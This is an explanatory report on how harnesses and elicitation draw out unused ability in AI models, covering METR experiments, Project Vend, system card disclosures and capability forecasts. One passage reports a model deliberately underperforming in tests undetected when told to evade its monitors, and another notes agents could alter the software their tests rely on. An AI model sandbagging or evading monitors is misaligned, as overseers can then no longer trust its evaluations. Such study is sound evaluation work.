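In a basic harness, o1-preview did worse than models already available to the public. It had trouble using tools and reacting to their results, although its plans and corrections seemed better than those of other models. METR therefore built a harness that used o1-preview to advise other models and chose among several options at each step. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did in METR's baseline harness.

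Only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect a fundamental limitation of o1-preview. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities, partly because a little work on the harness had helped so much. But some of the gain may have come from the models that received the advice, and the improved agent only matched a model that was already publicly available. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests they mostly fixed a mismatch between o1-preview and the basic harness.

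Counting the failures that look fixable can overstate how much ability a model has left unused. When METR evaluated GPT-4o, it examined 152 failed runs and judged that 78 of the failures were spurious and seemed easy to fix with general improvements. METR staff have since estimated that, in experiments with earlier models, a small amount of effort fixed only about half of the failures they classified this way. At that rate, the same effort would fix about a quarter of GPT-4o's failures, and some of those runs would then fail for another reason.

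The most likely explanation for METR's varying results is that developers had prepared the models for agent work to different degrees. METR considered the June 2023 version of GPT-4 competently trained for this work. The o1-preview model reasoned in a new way but used tools badly, which left a lot for a harness to fix. By the time of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, developers routinely trained models to act as agents. If this explanation is right, an overhang is most likely when a new type of model appears, and it shrinks as developers adapt their training. Four or five models are too few to confirm the pattern.

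Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour that a model has already picked up from its first training run. The developers of OLMoE, an open model, raised its average score on their tests from 35 to 48 by revising the post-training and leaving most of the earlier training unchanged. On this view, a developer's post-training and an outsider's harness draw on the same unused ability, and the developer gets to it first.

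The main counterargument is that post-training also teaches new skills. For instance, one model kept improving as its set of maths examples grew to 14 million. Interconnects replies that most of the improvement came from the early examples, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, achieves more with a few thousand problems. It also concedes that researchers find it hard to tell when a skill is entirely new.

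### Do racing developers leave more behind?

Some AI safety researchers argue that competition creates an overhang. Researchers discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after OpenAI released it, by trying new prompts and harnesses. A company in a race works on the next model instead of studying the current one, so it leaves much of the current model's ability undiscovered. A safety rule triggered by a model's measured ability may then take effect too late. Supporters of this argument are not troubled when they cannot name a hidden ability in today's models, because they expect people to learn far more about using these models over the next three years, as they did over the last three.

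Ryan Greenblatt, who built the GPT-4o harness for ARC-AGI, thinks the overhang has stayed about the same or shrunk since GPT-4. He thinks reinforcement learning has drawn out most of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of tasks developers train on and with a similar inference budget. In his view, spending vastly more on inference, perhaps more than a human worker would cost, might give models abilities 6 to 12 months early, though the expense would make this somewhat impractical.

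METR's 2026 comparison supports Greenblatt on coding. Products built by Anthropic and OpenAI did no better in it than METR's simpler harnesses, which makes the small gain in the earlier GPT-4 experiment harder to dismiss on the grounds that METR is not a commercial agent developer. Competition also gives developers a reason to draw out the abilities that earn them money, and coding is one of their main sources of revenue. Unused ability should therefore be greatest in work that earns less.

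A harder test of the overhang is whether the best possible harness would let a model from 6, 12 or 18 months ago match today's models. The ARC-AGI records allow a rough answer for puzzles. Greenblatt's harness kept GPT-4o, which had no training in extended reasoning, ahead for about six months, but the later harnesses for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro led for two months or less. Harnesses may provide even less of a lead on other tasks because the answers are harder to check.

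Those records also weaken one part of Greenblatt's case. He argues that little headroom remains partly because GPT-5's high reasoning setting is already expensive and is probably a reasonable use of inference compute. But a reasonable use may be far from the best one. Poetiq's harness scored higher than Google's Deep Think mode and cost less, so Google's own use of inference compute left considerable room for improvement.

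The claim that people will know much more in three years is harder to test now. But if it is true, old models should perform better in newer harnesses, which researchers can check as long as the models remain available. The frozen Qwen model showed no upward trend across successive releases of Qwen Code, though those releases spanned only a few months.

### Messy tasks and computer use

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, so developers can most easily train models on tasks with clear answers. According to the forum post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon*, Greenblatt has described agents as strongest at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR has suggested a similar reason for agents' better results on MirrorCode, a newer set of coding tasks. Those tasks have precise specifications that a program can check, and AI companies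 may already train on similar ones.

The post's own analysis supports this only weakly. It used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's tasks on various factors and looked at which ones predicted difficulty for AI agents. Simple, measurable properties described the agents' strengths poorly, so a task that is easy to check is not always one that agents do well.

Agents seem to perform worse in ordinary settings than on coding benchmarks. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Developers may have drawn out less of the ability these jobs need, or the models may lack it.

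Greenblatt proposes handling this uncertainty cautiously by assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at messy work as it already is at the tasks it was trained on. METR similarly treats benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what agents can do in practice. This approach works only if the two kinds of work can be sensibly compared. Even if a programming task and running a shop both take a day, success at one doesn't clearly show how well an agent could do the other.

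The same problem affects computer use, in which an agent looks at a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard. Developers had put less effort into it than into coding, which could explain some of the errors. But the interface is also awkward for a language model and uses many tokens, so computer use might have lagged behind coding even with equal effort. Developers may now be putting more effort into it, since OpenAI now advertises computer use and browsing among GPT-6 Astra's main strengths.

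### Project Vend: new tools and new models at once

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, supplied the software and restocked the shelves. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, write notes, message customers and suppliers, and set prices.

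The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius did not take the order. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. It announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Anthropic thought that many of these mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, meaning careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. In effect, it was claiming that Sonnet 3.7 had a large elicitation gap as a shopkeeper. Testing this would require putting Sonnet 3.7 in a better harness and changing nothing else.

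Anthropic changed much more in the second phase of the project, replacing the model twice and rebuilding much of the harness. Its second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful business, with few loss-making weeks towards the end.

| Change | Type | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 replaced by Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Model | No separate measurement |
| Customer records, and purchase costs always visible | Harness | No separate measurement |
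| Web browser and better product research | Harness | "Helped a lot" |
| Instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting | Harness | Among the most effective changes; higher prices and longer but more realistic waits |
| A second agent acting as chief executive | Harness | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |
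| A separate agent for custom merchandise | Harness | Many profitable products |
| Stronger prompts | Harness | Fewer unwise discounts |

The instruction to check before quoting is the best evidence that the harness helped, because the behaviour it targeted improved. The instruction contains no knowledge about any particular product, so the obstacle it removed was fairly general. But Sonnet 4.5 may follow such an instruction more reliably than Sonnet 3.7 would have, and the report does not separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the model change.

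The chief executive agent probably contributed little. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite this agent, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

Other changes were unrelated to AI. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to profit from the metal cubes. Anthropic's employees grew tired of pushing for discounts, and the project opened shops in New York and London. Profit over time therefore doesn't measure how much of Sonnet 3.7's ability was unused.

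Testing each of the two models in both the old and the new harness would separate the main effects. This would be much easier in a simulation than in four shops, and Andon Labs already has one called Vending-Bench, in which models manage an imaginary vending business. More inference does not always improve results there. According to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum setting, so testing only at the maximum would have understated what the model could do.

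Some of Claudius's weaknesses remained after all the changes. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. It offered another employee a job as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many such problems come from training the models to be helpful. If so, further training may fix them better than more tools would. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, the vending machine had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. Models also improved over that period, so the expansion does not measure the effect of better harnesses alone.

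### What developers disclose, and what outsiders can check

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. In the o1 card, OpenAI says it used custom training, harnesses and prompting where relevant to get the best results in its tests for dangerous abilities. For hacking challenges, it gives enough detail for others to judge this effort. The models had a standard set of security tools, up to 60 rounds of tool use and 12 attempts at each challenge.

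Those tests still understated the released model because they used a near-final version of o1-preview, which solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges. The final version solved 43.0%. Someone who compared the near-final score with a later result from outside OpenAI could easily mistake this change in the model for scaffolding overhang.

External testers depend heavily on what the developer tells them. Before METR published its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. The assurance also covered only techniques OpenAI knew about, so it could not rule out the later discovery of better ones.

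Some evidence suggests that developers themselves find large gains when they try new harnesses before release. According to the forum analysis *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model reached a 427-fold speedup with one experimental harness, on a test with a 100-fold threshold. Anthropic associates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. The score was so far above the threshold that the test could no longer rule out the ability it was meant to measure. The analysis adds that Anthropic then based its judgement about the model's autonomy mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions.

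Developers also judge new models partly by comparison with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Such a comparison saves work when the earlier assessment was sound. But if testers missed some of Fable 5's abilities, the comparison could lead them to underestimate Opus 5 too.

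OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Still, the finding makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, even after a lot of work on the harness. OpenAI classified Astra as having reached its Critical level for hacking because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This classification takes account of what a harness could supply.

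Outsiders can check a developer's elicitation most easily on harmless tasks. They can run the released model in their own harness, record the spending and compare the result with the published score. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra allow this comparison for puzzle games. A large gain within weeks, on the same budget, would suggest that the developer had missed something fairly easy to find.

The same check is much harder for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A public user who gets a low score on such a task cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards blocked it. Testers would need access to the less restricted version to find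 out.

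## Unhobbling as a term in capability forecasts

Forecasters have to make assumptions about models' unused ability, even when nobody can check them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* makes this explicit by treating "unhobbling" as one of three sources of AI progress, alongside larger training runs and better algorithms. The category covers both harnesses and further training, so a forecast based on it can come true even if no released model improves.

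### Aschenbrenner's three sources of progress

Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms add about the same amount by reducing the compute needed for a given result.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023 | Forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
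|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Both together | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, with a best guess of 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Unhobbling has no number. Aschenbrenner calls it the hardest of the three to quantify, and guesses that its gains have been roughly as large as those from the other two. He bases this on six past examples:

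- **Training on human ratings.** People preferred a small model trained this way to an untrained one more than 100 times its size.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** On maths and reasoning problems, it was worth more than ten times the training compute.
- **Harnesses.** GPT-3.5 in a simple harness beat GPT-4 without one on short programming problems. On SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved about 2% of tasks, and Devin's harness raised this to between 14% and 23%.
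- **Tools.** ChatGPT gained a web browser and the ability to run code.
- **Longer context windows.** GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens at once, and Gemini 1.5 Pro more than a million.
- **Later post-training.** OpenAI's updates raised GPT-4's score on the MATH benchmark from about 50% to 72%.

The first and last examples change a model's weights, and longer context windows arrived with new models. Only step-by-step prompting, harnesses and tools could have helped someone using a frozen model. The SWE-bench example also exaggerates the effect of a good harness, because its 2% baseline is about what GPT-4 scored in the early retrieval harness, which could not run code.

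Aschenbrenner's other main piece of evidence is METR's GPT-4 experiment. As described earlier, most of the gain in that experiment came from OpenAI's training, not from the harness. OpenAI's further training accounted for more than half of even the post-release rise, from 20% to nearly 40%.

### The agent-like coworker of 2027

Aschenbrenner expected three further changes to turn chatbots into agents:

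1. **Onboarding.** He compared GPT-4 to a clever employee who started work five minutes ago and has not read any of the company's documents. A very long context window might let a company give a model that background.
2. **Long thinking.** He estimated that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning before losing its way. At 100 tokens a minute, that equals a few minutes of human thought, whereas millions of tokens would equal months.
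3. **Using a computer.** A model would join video calls, read shared documents and operate ordinary programs, as an office worker does.

He roughly estimated how much models could gain from long thinking. In research on the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models followed the same rule, 10,000 times as much reasoning would be worth more than 1,000 times the training compute, a gain he compared to the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

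He expected these changes to produce, by 2027, a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could brief like a new employee and leave to work on a project for weeks. He acknowledged that this was very uncertain and that unhobbling could stall, leaving companies with expert chatbots instead.

### Objections to the category

Critics object that almost any failure can be attributed to hobbling. Aschenbrenner rated GPT-4 as about equal to a smart high-school student and attributed most of its failures to hobbling rather than to missing intelligence, so it is hard to see what could prove the rating wrong. The objection is weaker against his forecast, which names three specific changes and a date.

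The unhobbling term is also hard to estimate because nobody has measured how much better elicitation could achieve. Scher illustrates this with a deliberately extreme claim, that a strong team with four years and a tenth of the original training compute could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. Scher thinks most people concerned about AI risk would call this false, but sees no way to refute it. Developers replace flagship models within months, so nobody gets to spend four years on one. Without an upper limit on the gains from elicitation, forecasters can make the unhobbling term almost as large as they like.

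In 2024, some readers also thought the gap between chatbots and agents would be hard to close. Longer context windows had helped programmers less than expected, and Aschenbrenner said little about how a model would stay on track through a long chain of reasoning. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough, but conceded in a footnote that long thinking would require "a new kind of training".

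The best reply to this last objection is that the training soon worked. OpenAI released o1-preview about three months after the essay and announced o3 that December. At least one sceptic then accepted that extra inference compute could produce better reasoning. Interconnects adds that reinforcement learning on some maths problems can teach even a raw model to write out a full chain of reasoning. This suggests that much of the necessary ability was already there, as Aschenbrenner had argued. But bringing it out required training new weights, so the reply supports his broad category without showing that outsiders could have brought out the same ability in GPT-4.

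### Which of the three changes arrived

Onboarding has partly arrived, and outsiders have contributed more to it than to the other changes. Developers supplied longer context windows, while harnesses supply saved notes, company files and skill files. The skill-file results described earlier suggest that an agent can use background information someone has prepared for it, but is much worse at working out what it needs to know, as a new employee must.

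The ability to think at length came mainly from training. Greenblatt's ARC-AGI harness got some of this benefit from GPT-4o, but reasoning models soon overtook it. Models now reason at the length Aschenbrenner imagined, although his conversion of tokens into human time has not proved accurate. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute, the 138,000 tokens that Gemini 3 Deep Think used on one easy puzzle would equal 23 hours of human thought, but people typically solve such puzzles in minutes.

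How long agents can work alone depends heavily on the task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that agents' time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, compared with the factor of 4 its author had expected. The horizon is shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks.

Computer use also seems to come more from training, since OpenAI presents it as a strength of GPT-6 Astra itself. But the harness has to supply the screenshots and pass on the mouse clicks, and nobody seems to have measured the two contributions separately. Many agents also work through a command line instead of the screen, so they can do much office work without the skill Aschenbrenner had in mind.

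Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reports that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. The forecasters' median dates are still later than 2027 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. This milestone covers a narrower range of work than Aschenbrenner's remote worker, but requires more capability at that work.

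### SaferAI's attempt to supply the missing number

In March 2024, SaferAI published *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos. It was an early attempt to estimate how much more dangerous a leaked or openly released model could become as people found better ways to use it. They started from Davidson and colleagues' list of techniques and the compute-equivalent gain of each, added several more techniques, and combined them in three steps.

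They first converted each gain to a value for an "average task". WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser, had a gain of about 20 on answering questions. They judged that question answering made up two-fifths of the tasks that mattered, so they lowered the gain to 8.

Next, they combined techniques of the same type. Since similar techniques overlap, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the larger one. Toolformer had a gain of 7, but they thought it overlapped heavily with the earlier tools, which had a combined gain of 9. They used a power of 0.3, so the new total was 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

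Finally, they combined the five types by counting the largest in full, raising the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on. The table applies this formula to their totals for October 2023.

| Type of technique | Total gain | Power | Factor in the overall total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better fine-tuning data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
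| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column together gives an overall gain of about 45,000-fold. In May 2020, the only technique on the list was putting solved examples in the prompt, which gave a 26-fold gain. Between the two dates, the overall gain grew about ninefold a year on average, close to the tenfold rate that Lifland and colleagues got by fitting a line through all the dates.

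Most of that growth came from techniques that involve training. Applying the same formula only to prompting, scaffolding and majority voting, which don't change the model's weights, gives a total of about 500 in October 2023, or growth of about 2.4 times a year from the same starting point. Even this rate includes higher spending, because the largest scaffolding gain came from LATS, which multiplied the cost of each answer by about 160. That exceeds the limit of 100 set in their own definition.

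The paper warns readers against taking its number too seriously, because the result depends on powers that are guesses. Changing the 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the yearly rate from 10 to 4, and changing it to 0.8 raises the rate to 40. One of the few available checks suggested that some of the powers were too low. LATS was expected to replace an older technique, ReAct, but on one set of questions the gain from using both was slightly more than the product of their separate gains.

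Other signs suggest that the total is too high. It relies on Davidson and colleagues' data, which are biased towards favourable benchmarks, and it does not hold inference spending constant. Taken literally, a 45,000-fold gain would let GPT-2 with every technique added beat a plain model trained with GPT-4's compute, which Aschenbrenner puts at 3,000 to 10,000 times GPT-2's. Yet Lifland and colleagues consider it practically impossible to raise GPT-2 to GPT-4's level at competitive programming. They expect diminishing returns for any one model, but their data could not show this because researchers test new techniques on new models.

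They mainly concluded that someone should run the experiments, keeping the model fixed and recording its scores directly instead of converting them into training compute. Lifland later gave the projection little weight in his own forecasting. In his May 2025 notes, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (Lifland, 2025), he lists the tenfold rate but advises taking it "very lightly". He wants to count such techniques only to the extent that other estimates leave them out.

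### A forecast for weak and strong elicitation

A forecaster can also predict benchmark scores directly, without using training compute. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) did this for SWE-bench Verified, with one forecast for agents in a simple harness and another for the best agents anyone would build.

Their method has two steps. The first uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer. Leading models' ratings had risen in almost a straight line over time. The second step uses an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the rating. When the researchers tested the method on 38 older models and six other benchmarks, its typical error for leading models was about 10 percentage points.

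For the lower forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in one harness with a shell, Python and a file editor. Each model had one attempt per task and a limit of 50 messages. For the upper forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. The researchers say the best public harnesses typically use more inference or build in knowledge of the benchmark.

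Some of that difference may be scaffolding overhang. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% around its release. If the 62.2% came from the same version, outsiders added 13 points before the end of the year, though probably at a higher cost per task.

| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast for January 2026 | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 54% | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent) |
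| Best harness | 87% | 80.9% (highest that OpenAI cited in February 2026) |
| Difference | 33 points | 4 points |

The upper forecast was about 6 points too high, which is reasonable for a forecast made a year ahead. The lower one was 23 points too low, even though mini-SWE-agent offers fewer tools than the researchers' harness. The researchers had also expected the best agents to reach 90% in March 2026 and agents in a simple harness to reach it almost two years later, in January 2028.

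Pimpale and colleagues had warned about the most likely cause of the error. They fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning training became common, and wrote that such training might make progress faster than they predicted. Reasoning training also seems to have reduced models' need for elaborate harnesses. A forecaster who assumed that the best harness would always add about 30 points would have been badly wrong within a year.

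The benchmark's faulty tasks make the true gap harder to judge. An agent that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, which is below the upper forecast and leaves little room for scores to differ between harnesses. The 4-point gap is good evidence that elaborate harnesses had stopped adding much on this benchmark, but weak evidence about how much they add on harder work.

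A small gap can also mean that few people have looked for a better harness. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the researchers forecast 55% with a simple harness and 66% with the best. They attribute the smaller gap to developers having spent far less effort on harnesses for Cybench.

### Counting harness progress twice

The upper forecast already includes progress in harnesses, because the leaderboard scores behind it came from better harnesses as well as better models. Adding a separate term for unhobbling would count that progress twice.

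Suppose researchers test the newest model every January, both in a simple harness that never changes and in the best harness available.

| Year | Simple harness | Best harness | Advantage of the best harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 2 | 38% | 52% | 14 points |
| 3 | 46% | 64% | 18 points |

The best score rises by 12 points a year, so extending the trend in a straight line gives 76% in year 4. Those 12 points already include the 4 that harnesses have been adding each year, so a forecaster who might add them again and predict 80% would be counting them twice. Predicting the parts separately also gives 76%, with 54% from the simple harness and 22 points from the advantage of better ones.

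Neither trend predicts how the year-3 model will score in year 4 if its weights stay the same. It won't gain the 8 points that come from replacing the model. It will rise from 64% to 68% if the other 4 points come from better software that also works with older models, but will stay at 64% if they come from newer models making better use of the same harness. A forecast of the best available AI can therefore be accurate and still greatly overstate how much a released model will improve.

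Overlaps of this kind are easy to miss when a forecast uses several measures of progress. To illustrate the effect of better algorithms, Aschenbrenner estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH fell nearly 1,000-fold in less than two years, from Minerva with a majority vote over 64 answers to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some of the saving probably came from better post-training, which he counts as unhobbling, and his list of unhobblings includes GPT-4's improvement on the same benchmark. The overlap has little effect on his forecast because he assumes a much lower rate of algorithmic progress there and doesn't quantify unhobbling.

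Counting the same gains twice could cause a large error. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland's best guess was that all software improvements together were worth about 6.3 times more training compute each year. Multiplying this by SaferAI's tenfold rate would give 63, but some of the test scores behind the 6.3 came from models given five solved examples in the prompt, a technique that SaferAI's rate also counts.

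### Harnesses in AI Futures' 2026 forecasts

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shows how a current forecast can include harness progress without naming it. It extrapolates METR's time horizons. After adding newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one. These and other changes moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

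The update does not adjust separately for harnesses. METR always measures a model inside a harness, so its trend already reflects any improvement in the harnesses it uses. The trend could still miss gains from commercial products that METR does not use, but METR found no clear sign of such gains when it compared its harnesses with Claude Code and Codex in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, links the recent pace to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of all compute spending. By that explanation, most of the trend comes from new weights.

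In August 2026, the forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways of estimating when coding will be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which measures how much AI adds to the coding work that people and agents get done together. It gives uplift the most weight, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift an Automated Coder would require. Time horizons, however, are easier to measure.

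Both additions reflect the products that people use, including their harnesses. The forecasting model then relates uplift to "effective compute". Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives Epoch AI's definition of this term as the increase in scale needed to match a model's performance without innovation. If a better harness makes programmers faster while the AI model stays the same, a curve fitted to past uplift will attribute the gain to effective compute. This doesn't skew the forecast as long as harnesses and AI models keep improving together at their past rates. The forecast would be too optimistic if harness progress stopped and too cautious if it sped up.

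Software that coordinates teams of agents could cause such a speed-up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes people experimenting aggressively with this software, and suggests that agents could do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams because they are cheaper and more patient. The post says it is unclear how far this will go within months. It also suggests judging a large project by how long a team of people would need, since a team can finish some projects much sooner than one person. METR's tasks, which take people up to about 20 hours, have been too short for this to make much difference.

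## Spread to open-weight models and actors with few resources

A forecast of the best available AI does little to predict who will be able to use it. When someone publishes a better harness, anyone can pair it with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A small company or a criminal group might then get abilities that previously required a leading developer's newest model. How often this happens depends on how much the harness still helps with a different model and a smaller budget.

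### From a published technique to a downloaded model

A scaffolding technique spreads to open-weight models in three steps. It becomes public through a paper, an open-source release or a leak. A programmer builds it into an open harness. Someone then connects that harness to an open-weight model on their own or rented computers. None of this requires permission from the model's developer, who cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

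Running an open-weight model in an existing harness is usually easy. Liu and Han ran two Qwen models on their own servers, in the same three harnesses they used for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One of them, Claude Code, is closed-source, but it can connect to other companies' models through a compatibility layer, software that translates between two request formats. People can therefore use an open-weight model even with a closed harness, without copying the harness's code.

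Moving a harness can still cause minor problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that software on some of the test computers had to be repaired before two open harnesses would install. In 13 of 5,778 runs, the agent and the grader used different versions of a component, and the grader crashed.

### What is cheap to copy

| Part | Cost to the next user |
|---|---|
| Harness code | Almost nothing |
| Prompts and skill files | Almost nothing once an expert has written them |
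| Expert judgement about goals and answers | High, because each user needs it |
| Inference compute | The full price again on every task |
| A model trained for the harness | Very high, unless its developer releases the weights |

Skill files turn some expert knowledge into text that anyone can copy. *SkillsBench* found that agents write poor skill files for themselves, so an expert still has to write them, though perhaps only once for each kind of task. A user with no knowledge of the field still cannot tell from the file whether the agent's answer is wrong.

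Copying a harness doesn't reduce the cost of running it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents' success on the Cybench hacking challenges rose steadily as the budget per challenge grew. On defensive work, investigating records of past attacks, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. In these tests, a shortage of money would have held back an attacker more than a defender.

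A harness also brings its own kinds of failure. Vats and Golev found that, with both of their models, Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands sometimes submitted a plausible but wrong solution, and OpenCode often ran out of time. Someone who copies a harness has to learn which of its results to distrust.

The last row of the table matters most for companies that train their models inside their own harnesses. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. A harness taken from a leading company may therefore work less well than hoped with someone else's model. But developers of open-weight models can also train their models inside a harness, and some build their own. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, advertises that its harness scores 2.4 points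 higher than Claude Code with the same model, though a gain that small could be chance.

### DeepSeek R1-0528 at 33% and 57.6%

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-0528, an open-weight reasoning model, in May 2025. The model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified when Brand and Denain tested it with tools from the SWE-agent harness. DeepSeek reported a score of 57.6% with Agentless, which is free to download.

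This 25-point gap is much larger than the 10 points GPT-4o gained from a similar change of harness. One possible cause is that some models had trouble calling SWE-agent's tools, though Brand and Denain don't say whether R1-0528 was one of them. In Agentless, the model only has to write text, so a model that reasons well but uses tools badly should lose less there.

Agentless generates many candidate fixes, and the extra spending on them may also explain part of the gap, since the two scores are not matched for cost. DeepSeek had an interest in reporting a high score.

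The gap reflects poor elicitation in the lower score. It is not scaffolding overhang, because Agentless was about ten months old when R1-0528 came out. Still, anyone who relied on the 33% score would have badly underestimated what the free weights could do with a free harness on the day of release.

### Newer models need less help

More recent open-weight models depend much less on the choice of harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three of them on 642 coding tasks, with a limit of 50 minutes per task. The numbers in brackets are tasks solved out of the 51 hardest.

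| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

mini-SWE-agent's developers describe it as a 100-line program. Replacing it with the best of the other two added 0.2 points for Kimi K3, 1 point for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points for Inkling. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of all the tasks and 50 of the hardest 51. On those 51 tasks, Inkling remained 18 behind in its best harness. The comparison may slightly flatter the open-weight models, because the researchers graded the harness runs on the computer the agent had used, where an agent could have altered the software that the tests rely on.

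These results suggest that most of the coding ability that spreads now comes from the model itself. Someone with few resources can get nearly all of Kimi K3's score on these tasks with a harness that any competent programmer could write.

Longer jobs give a similar result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents 58 sequences of coding requests. In mini-SWE-agent, Kimi K3 completed 30 of them on its first attempt and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39. The researchers also tried Codex CLI, OpenHands and Pi with these two models and two others. None of these three harnesses raised any model's score, and in five of the twelve comparisons the score fell by more than chance would explain. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke existing code more often in the other harnesses, failing tests it was supposed to keep passing in 36% to 62% of the sequences, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent.

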